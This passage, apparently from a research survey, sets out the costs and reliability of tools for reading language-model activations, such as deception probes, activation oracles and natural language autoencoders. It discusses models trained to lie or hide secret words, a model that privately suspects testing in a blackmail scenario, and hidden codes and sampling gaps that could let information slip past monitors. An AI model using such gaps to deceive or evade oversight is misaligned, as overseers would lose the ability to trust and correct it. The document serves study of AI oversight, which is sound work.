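The game is easier than the vault because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This suggests the probe reads more than a copy, although no model lied reliably in that version. Shifting the Gemma model's activations along the probe's direction turned at most 2 of 1,000 lies into truthful answers, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probe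 reads.

Mallen and colleagues raised the same ambiguity in 2023 with "quirky" models, which they trained to answer wrongly in some contexts. According to Jayabahu, they found that probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the model didn't. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also read the true bit in middle layers and reversed it only in later ones. The choice of layer may therefore help, but confirming this requires labelled lies, which an overseer who has never caught the model lying doesn't have.

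### Detection rates and false alarms

Deception probes score very well in the best conditions. Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and tested them on other kinds of strategic deception. But he also cites Natarajan and colleagues, who found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in such probes' scores.

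A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of a Gemini model working as an agent. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even at the 2% threshold, checking 100,000 neutral turns would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

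*AgentDecept* replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and these probes read that model's activations, not Gemini's. They can therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not anything Gemini computed that left no trace there. Such a probe may be a low-compute way to monitor outputs, but it can't elicit what the original model knew.

Probe accuracy also depends on the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and exceeded 90% on versions trained for reasoning. The researchers also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the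 model, so two accurate probes may be detecting quite different things.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Christiano and colleagues' first plan depends on a reporter trained on easy questions also working on hard ones. Probes sometimes generalise this way. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised reasonably well from limited supervision, and describes them as a promising approach to the problem. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. It had an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

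*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple factual statements transferred well to other simple statements but poorly to harder factual tasks, in all five prompt formats tested. Since transfer was poor even on tasks with known answers, a high score on easy questions is little reason to trust a probe on questions that nobody can answer.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from a model in its usual assistant role and treats a consistent answer as the model's default belief. It then tests whether probes can recover this belief when the model plays a character who contradicts it. To be sure that the model knows the answer, the paper discards questions the assistant gets wrong, which leaves only questions that people can already answer.

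A model's answer can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the first turn of a dialogue and kept it fixed while the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept. The reading may reflect the answer the model is currently committed to, which could differ from what an overseer means by the model's knowledge.

Researchers can make the tests harder by using a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes one that withholds information about vulnerabilities in code and resists the elicitation methods tried on it. Since the researchers know what information is being withheld, they can score new methods on how well they recover it.

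Software vulnerabilities, lies and arithmetic mistakes are all still human concepts, however. These experiments show that truth is often easy to decode, but that a probe can easily read something else instead. They don't test a network whose concepts take more computation to translate into human terms than simulating a person would. Researchers could approach that case with the Game of Life by training a predictor on individual cells and a reporter on labels from people who see only the totals. They would know the true patterns, so they could check whether, as the patterns get larger, training produces a reporter that translates or one that simulates a person.

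## What does it cost to read activations with current tools?

The predictor that guards the diamond is imaginary, but there are several tools for reading the activations of real language models, and their developers have published some figures on the resources they require. The tools that require the least return a number or a list of words. The newer ones return sentences that anyone can read, but they need a second language model to write them.

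Developers usually report computing costs in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one GPU, the type of chip used to train and run large models. If an H100, a common GPU, rents for $3 an hour, 1,000 GPU-hours cost $3,000, about as much as three days' work by a researcher who costs an employer $250,000 a year.

### Scores, word lists and features

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 20,000 operations for an activation of 10,000 numbers. A model with 100 billion weights does ten million times as many operations to process one token, so a developer could run a probe on every token with very little extra computation. The overseer sees one score per position and has to choose a threshold above which to look more closely. Nearly all the effort goes into collecting labelled examples, training the probe and testing it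 on new cases. Each new question needs another probe, since a score for whether the model suspects it is being tested doesn't show whether it thinks its user is a doctor.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the step that normally turns the final residual stream into token scores and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In the Kyle scenario, an overseer might see "test" among the highest-scoring tokens halfway through the model. But the lens gives a separate list of tokens for each layer and position, so a 100-layer model reading a 10,000-token transcript produces a million lists. A single token can also be ambiguous, because "test" could refer to a safety test, a blood test or a software test.

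A sparse autoencoder replaces the vocabulary with a dictionary that it learns during training. It approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that direction in h. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one activation. Researchers call the directions features. A feature has no name at first. To find out what it stands for, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and looks for something they have in common.

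The developer trains the dictionary and labels its features once. Running the dictionary on a transcript takes little computation but produces a lot to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or the choice of a particular word. If 100 features are active at each position, a transcript of 10,000 tokens produces a million activations.

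Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to reduce this load by averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. A turn of 1,000 tokens would give 100 active features instead of 100,000. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest features for individual tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature for the turn was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

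When the researchers had a language model compare the two types of feature, it chose the turn features as the better full description 77% of the time. However, it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using turn features, compared with 95% using token features, so averaging loses some detail. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

### Attribution graphs

Lists of features show what an activation contains, but not how the model got from one step to the next. An attribution graph is meant to show this for a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts the output of the model's feed-forward networks instead of rebuilding an activation.

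Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder, keep attention fixed as it was in the original run, and add corrections for the transcoder's errors. For that one prompt, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. A program can calculate all these effects and draw them as a graph from the prompt to the output.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from those features to "DAG". People have already simplified this graph by grouping similar features and naming them. A raw graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20%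 of the behaviour explained, but the smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 H100-hours for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 for one with 9 billion. The graphs themselves take much less computation, but people have to interpret them, which Anthropic estimated in 2025 takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript separately would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Researchers instead choose a few outputs that seem worth explaining. Anthropic said that analyzing the thousands of words in a modern chain of thought would require a better method and better ways to interpret its results, perhaps with help from AI.

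Sharing a tool saves only part of this effort. Anthropic (2025) released code for making attribution graphs, and a public website lets anyone generate them for some popular open-weight models. An outside auditor of one of these models can skip nearly all of the one-time setup but still has to spend hours on each graph.

### Activation oracles

An overseer can ask a second language model questions about the activations instead of interpreting features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train such a model in *Activation Oracles* by starting with a copy of the model they want to study and adjusting only a small set of added weights.

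To use the oracle, they run the original model on a text and save its activations from one layer, at one or more positions. They then write the oracle a prompt that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each saved activation and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. While the oracle processes the prompt, a program adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, in an early layer:

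h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it to h. The oracle therefore receives activations from different layers at a similar strength. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacing h with the saved activation, but this made activations grow too much during training. After the addition, the oracle runs as usual and writes its answer.

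Training used about a million examples. In some, the original model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" In others, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions from existing collections of labelled text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it received the activations for a short stretch of text and had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after that stretch. These prediction examples need no labels, so developers can make as many as they like from ordinary text.

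Training an oracle took 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 H200-hours for one with 70 billion. The H200 is a similar chip with more memory. At the assumed price, training the larger oracle would cost only a few hundred dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. They gave the oracle the activations from a whole prompt and asked a single question. In another test, to find out how extra training had changed a model, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. An existing method for reading these differences needed about 100 trial runs to find a good setting for each task, but the oracle needed no such tuning.

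The overseer sees a short answer, which takes seconds to read and can cover a whole passage. But someone has to think of the question, and its wording can affect the answer. For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and kept the one that did better on prompts with known answers. A team investigating an unknown problem couldn't choose the wording this way, because it would have no known answers to check against.

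The fixed cost of training an oracle can also cover more than one model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then used the oracles on altered copies of those models. If this works well enough, a developer who releases many versions of a model won't need a new oracle for each.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a specific question about it. Its two parts, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of a token's embedding, and writes four or five short snippets of text.

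The reconstructor's copy stops at the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple trained formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation h and the estimate ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

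FVE = 1 − L/V

V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, which is the error from guessing the mean every time. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. In early experiments without this stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

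The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that give a small error, with a penalty that keeps its language from drifting too far. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reach 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so progress slows as training continues.

An overseer can read the resulting description without special training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and generated a text description of the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". The description also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt, so an overseer can't take every detail literally.

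A tool that doesn't need a question can save effort when a team doesn't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the reply began, as if the model were treating it as the user's native language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They doubt that they would have thought to ask an oracle a question that led to the same discovery.

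For Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each. That is 16 × 36 = 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at the assumed price, excluding the cost of writing the summaries and training on them. During this stage, the fraction of variance explained rose from 0.38 to 0.71.

Each NLA reads only one layer, and the choice of layer can affect what it reveals. In one model with a hidden objective, an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint produced terms related to the objective, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. A team that didn't know which layer to read might need several NLAs, and training three would take 1,728 GPU-hours for a model like Gemma. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training may be too expensive at the scale of frontier models, although they trained an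 NLA for Opus 4.6.

An activation oracle made from a trained verbalizer did better than one with no earlier training on activations. But training the oracle first to reproduce the text before an activation often worked about as well and took less computation, so a team that only wants to ask questions about activations has little reason to train an NLA first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for certain public models. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four of these on altered copies of the models, each of which had learned to conceal a word. Without further training, the verbalizers named the concealed word at 14–27% of positions. An auditor may therefore be able to reuse an NLA on a modified model instead of training a new one, which could cost more than the rest of the audit.

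### How long would it take to read every description?

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. If a token averages 0.75 words and a person reads 240 words a minute, a transcript of 10,000 tokens (7,500 words) takes about 31 minutes to read. With one activation per token, the descriptions would total 5 million tokens, or 3.75 million words, and take about 260 hours to read, which is six and a half 40-hour weeks.

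A model with 27 billion weights needs about 2.7 × 10^17 operations to generate 5 million tokens. At the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume for training, one H100 could do this in nine minutes. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take only an hour and a half. For a single transcript from a model of this size, reading the text would therefore take much longer than generating it.

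For a developer who wants to monitor a model throughout training, computation is the bigger obstacle. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, and a training run can involve an enormous number of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider monitoring throughout training with NLAs infeasible, though they think probes or sparse autoencoders might work. In May 2026 Anthropic said it was working on cheaper NLAs.

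Torrielli and colleagues found that the released verbalizers produce descriptions of only 130 tokens on average. At that length, the time needed to read the descriptions for the same transcript would fall to about 68 hours, which is still more than a hundred times as long as reading the transcript.

### Reading only some positions

To check whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted the model as suspicious if any description indicated suspicion. A language model judged the descriptions, but a person could read all 50 in about 78 minutes if each were 500 tokens long, or about 20 minutes if each were 130 tokens long.

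Random sampling can easily miss something that appears in only a few places. If a fraction p of positions would reveal the suspicion, the chance that 50 random positions all miss it is about

(1 − p)^50

Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen positions has an 8% chance of missing every informative one if 5% of positions are informative, and a 60% chance if only 1% are. In the blackmail test, descriptions of the sampled activations indicated suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this happened partly because the written suspicion took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long. Sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

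Torrielli and colleagues looked for a better way to choose positions. They generated 4.7 million descriptions covering every position in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained attempts to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, one contained lies, and one came from the models with a concealed word. A language model judged whether each description was about the threat an auditor would be looking for. The researchers then tested whether they could have predicted the relevant positions without generating any descriptions.

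One way to select relevant descriptions is to use signals from the original model's computation, such as how uncertain it was about the next token or how much its activation changed from one token to the next. A simpler method usually worked better than the 13 signals tested. It used only a token's position in the conversation and whether the token belonged to the system's instructions, a user's message, the reply or the formatting between them. When relevant descriptions were uncommon, an average of 49% of the eight descriptions it selected per transcript were relevant, compared with 39% for the best combinations of signals and 19% for random choice.

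An auditor who reads 5% of positions may therefore lose very little. Torrielli and colleagues counted an audit as successful if at least one description was about the threat. On three of the four collections, the simple method's success rate was at least 95.8% of the rate achieved by describing every position. On the fourth, which covered lies, it was 81.3% of that rate, because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation. For concealed words, choosing positions at random achieved only 59.4% of the full rate.

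The method did worse when three relevant descriptions were required, keeping 78.5% of the success rate on one collection of attacks and 56.8% on concealed words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend giving more weight to a claim if it recurs at several positions, so reading fewer descriptions saves time but leaves less evidence for checking what they claim.

The savings for the 10,000-token transcript would be as follows:

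| What a person reads | Tokens to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 10,000 | 31 minutes |
| All positions, 500 tokens each | 5,000,000 | 260 hours |
| All positions, 130 tokens each | 1,300,000 | 68 hours |
| 5% of positions, 130 tokens each | 65,000 | 3.4 hours |
| 50 positions, 500 tokens each | 25,000 | 78 minutes |
| 50 positions, 130 tokens each | 6,500 | 20 minutes |

It is uncertain whether the 5% result holds for a transcript this long. Median transcript lengths in the four collections ranged from 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% was only about 4 to 13 positions. The simple method also requires a fixed amount of work up front, because it learns from transcripts with a description and a judgement for every position. It works best when the threat tends to appear in the same part of a conversation, but a model in the Kyle scenario might become suspicious anywhere in several thousand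 tokens of reasoning.

### Does understanding a larger model take proportionally more work?

Researchers disagree about how the human effort needed to understand a network grows with its size. On the hopeful view, a network may divide into parts that people can understand separately. A network ten times as large would then have about ten times as many parts and take about ten times as much work, or less if people recognise parts they have already studied in smaller networks. Similarly, no engineer can follow everything in a laptop down to the last logic gate, but different engineers understand different components and how they fit together.

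Sceptics reply that engineers designed laptops to be understandable in this way, while training only rewards a network for its outputs. The parts of a network may also affect each other in ways that people have to study pair by pair. Ten parts form 45 pairs, but 100 parts form 4,950, so ten times as many parts could take over a hundred times as much work. Any simplified description of a part also leaves something out, and the resulting errors can add up when people combine the descriptions. A more capable model may also use concepts that its overseers don't have.

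Even proportional growth could be too expensive. Researchers had spent about ten person-years understanding one image classifier, according to a rough estimate from 2020. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, while training a similar classifier cost about $50. Understanding the network therefore cost about 50,000 times as much as training one like it, though some of that money went toward learning how to do this kind of work.

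Whether this ratio gets worse also depends on how fast the cost of training grows. Developers usually train larger models on more data. If the data grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with ten times as many weights takes 100 times as much computation to train. If human effort grew only tenfold, the ratio of human effort to training cost would fall from 50,000 to 5,000. If people had to study every pair of parts, the ratio would stay about the same or rise slightly. The dispute is therefore largely about how many interactions between parts matter.

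The published figures for current tools give only indirect evidence, because they measure computation and not human work:

| Tool | Weights in the model it reads | GPU-hours to train |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for attribution graphs | 2 billion | 210 |
| Transcoder for attribution graphs | 9 billion | 3,844 |
| Activation oracle | 8 billion | 10 |
| Activation oracle | 70 billion | 90 |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | 27 billion | 576 |

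The cost of an oracle grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. The transcoder's cost rises about 18-fold for a model 4.5 times as large, but mostly because Ameisen and colleagues assume that the larger model needs 2.5 times as many features and three times as much training text. If bigger models do need more features, people also have more to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A person who labelled one every minute would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

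Text descriptions avoid some of this growth, since a 500-token description takes the same time to read whatever the model's size. But a description of fixed length might leave out more of what a larger model represents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the three NLAs different amounts of training, so the difference may not be due to size.

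### AI assistants that read the readings

Language models can take over much of the reading. They can label features, and they can search, group and summarise text descriptions as they would any other documents. People then spend their time checking the models' output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to grade descriptions for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and found that the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. Reading 186 descriptions of 500 tokens each takes just under five hours. After this check, the grader could go through descriptions from many transcripts without anyone reading them all. The researchers found the grader hard to design, because it had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test of the model from those that only mention the format of an exam question.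 A team with a different question would need to write new instructions for the grader and repeat the check.

An AI agent can also decide which activations to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate another model. The agent talks to the model, chooses activations to describe, tests its hypotheses and writes a report. An overseer who trusts the agent only has to read the report, which needn't be longer for a larger model.

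Assistants still need computation to read the descriptions. If each token in a transcript has a 500-token description, an assistant that reads them all reads 500 times as much text as one that reads only the transcript, so carefully choosing which positions to read helps assistants too.

Assistants could therefore keep human effort from growing with model size, but only if people can check an interpretation without redoing much of it. The grader was fairly easy to check because a person can see whether a description mentions a test. A claim about how thousands of features work together is much harder to check, since someone may have to trace the same connections that the assistant did. If larger models lead to more claims of this type, checking may take up the hours that assistants save on reading.

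## Do text descriptions of activations report what is there?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on a transcript of the Kyle scenario, and one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A person can read that in seconds, but checking whether the activation encoded that suspicion takes much longer. The verbalizer may have inferred on its own that the story looked staged, or it may have identified the general subject correctly and made up the rest.

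### Answers that come from the text

Researchers had tested earlier activation-to-text tools on simple facts. For example, one model would read a text that mentioned the United States, and a second model would have to name the country's currency from the first model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) adds an obvious control, which is to give the second model the text instead of the activations. These are the average accuracies over six types of fact, with the same model in both roles:

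| What the reader receives | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after training on questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| One activation, without such training | 38% | 27% |
| The text, without any activations | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the rebuilt text, was also right about 64% of the time. A reader could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. To separate the reader's knowledge from that of the model under study, they set up cases in which the two had learned different things. The readers often answered from their own knowledge. That would be a serious fault in oversight, because an overseer needs to know what the model concluded even when it was wrong.

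Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call the recovery of nearby text "text inversion". They expected the public activation oracles to be good at it, because about 600,000 of the oracles' million training examples involve predicting words near an activation. They therefore designed tests in which the nearby text doesn't reveal the answer.

In one test, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model problems that were either complete, such as one that stated a swimming pool's length and width, or missing something. They collected 54 passages from its reasoning that fitted both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The activations for these identical words could still differ because they also depended on the earlier text. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

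In another test, they edited a model's reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, and gave the oracle the activations for the same few tokens as before (". Wait,"). The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. What the oracle had learned in training also caused problems. When they asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, recommends also running every test without activations as a standard check, which only means asking each question twice.

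Some of these failures have other explanations. *Building better activation oracles* (2026) points out that the model may not have noticed that its problem was incomplete, in which case the oracle had nothing to find in its activations. The post also revisits a test of whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, on which Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance. In the new version, the oracle almost always answered "no", so it was right only half the time, but the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The activations did affect its scores, though an overseer would need some cases with known answers to decide how large a gap should count as a "yes".

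Repeated sampling can also filter out guesses. When the oracle was asked to name a secret word, 46.6% of its answers were right. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases. In 1,000 cases, an overseer would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them right, and discard roughly 280 correct answers along with the wrong ones. But repeated sampling does not filter out errors the oracle makes consistently. When Jakkli and colleagues asked for the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle output "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

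There is also evidence that these tools do more than recover text. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could report facts and tendencies that a model had learned from extra training and that didn't appear in its input. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the model's writing still looked normal to another language model.

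Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal things that a model can't report from the text. They trained an NLA on Qwen3-8B and used it to describe activations at four to eight random positions in blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English. They then asked Qwen for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text. Since the verbalizer is a copy of Qwen, ordinary text inversion doesn't easily explain this. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and answered far more accurately than Qwen did from either source, so an overseer with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for questions like these.

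### Right subject, wrong details

Some false claims are easy to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had a smaller Claude model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme, such as that a passage concerned the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about names. Claims about quotations and other details were right least often. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. One description, for example, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned.

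During training, the descriptions allowed better and better reconstructions, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. A developer therefore can't expect to eliminate confabulation just by training an NLA for longer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell which claims to trust. They described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several positions. Repetition is easy to check, but the verbalizer could also repeat a mistake, because nearby activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all.

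They also tried using the reconstructor to check claims in the descriptions. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the differences varied so much between texts that the test provides little evidence about any single claim.

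All these results concern claims about the text, and nobody knows whether the verbalizer's claims about the model's reasoning are equally accurate. The verbalizer was first trained on summaries based only on the text, so it learned to describe a passage but got no feedback at that stage on whether its claims about the model's internal reasoning were right.

### Finding the right activation with a wrong description

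In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently trained a pair of models much like an NLA on activations from Qwen3-8B. To test them, Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation, and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the correct original 95.7% of the time.

The descriptions were still often wrong. For a story where Alice gives Bob some apples, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Someone could still use it to pick out the right activation from 999 others if no other text was about a girl giving away countable objects. Similarly, you can point out the right person at a party as "the man drinking champagne" even if his glass contains sparkling water.

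Chalnev also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations:

| Question about the text | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it positive or negative? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in this biography a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
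| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is it in a given language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last figure rose to 78.5% when Chalnev included several languages in the training text, but it was still far below the probe's. The descriptions did worse on arithmetic. For problems with two-digit answers, such as "4 * 7 =", no description gave the right answer. A linear probe read the answer's first digit perfectly, so the descriptions left out information that the activations contained. Chalnev concludes that someone who already knows what to ask should train a probe.

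An overseer often has to choose between descriptions that differ in only one claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how well one public NLA supports such choices. The NLA's reconstructor turns each candidate description into an activation, and the test picks the description whose activation is closest to the real one. This method has an advantage over a human overseer, who can't compare a description with the raw numbers.

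The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in the right description to something that wasn't in the conversation. The original won only 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 73%. The test also treats the NLA's own description as true, though it may contain errors. The contrast is still large, and NLA training gives a reason to expect it. The training rewards a description for allowing its activation to be reconstructed, but never for ruling out a similar description that is false.

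Denamganaï suggests adding such comparisons to the training. A developer could make as many false descriptions as needed for claims about the text, but for claims about the model's reasoning, someone would first have to know which description is true. The diamond in the vault illustrates this problem.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that the description is true or correctly explains what the activation does in the model. They prefer explanations that researchers can test separately. For example, researchers who think a model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas" can replace the feature for Texas with one for California and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

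*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents a method that separates proposing descriptions from scoring them. A language model suggests short phrases, such as "black hole", and a program then works out how the model being studied represents each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation. A phrase doesn't rank higher just because a language model is likely to write it. In tests on five models, where each sentence only hinted at a concept, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the tool that supplied the initial clues. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases in every setting, so most failures occurred because the right phrase was never suggested. Unlike NLA training, the method compares competing descriptions directly, but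 it produces a ranked list of phrases, not a full account of what the model is thinking.

### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could in principle develop a code that people can't read. For example, the order of the snippets or an odd choice of synonym might encode information for the reconstructor that isn't in the words' ordinary meaning. An overseer would then see ordinary English and miss that information.

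Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If a code depended on wording or order, changing these should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French all caused only small drops in the fraction of variance explained, and the drops didn't grow during training. Cutting contradictory claims and shortening the description to two or three sentences did more harm, but both changes removed content.

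Denamganaï got a similar result with a different NLA. When a model that had taken no part in the training rewrote a description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far from the target as it did when the description was replaced with another activation's. The two studies make it unlikely that these NLAs depend much on hidden codes, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect codes would probably appear with enough training.

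A subtler problem is that a false statement can help the reconstructor because of its ordinary meaning, while still misleading a person. Paraphrasing the description or translating it into French can't detect this, because the meaning stays the same. For example, if a text is about a Korean class at one American university, naming another American university is false but still brings the reconstruction closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence of this. Deleting false claims related to the subject made the reconstruction worse than deleting unrelated false claims did.

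### Rewarding accuracy as well as reconstruction

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. A language model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, then scored it from 1 to 9. This score counted towards the verbalizer's reward.

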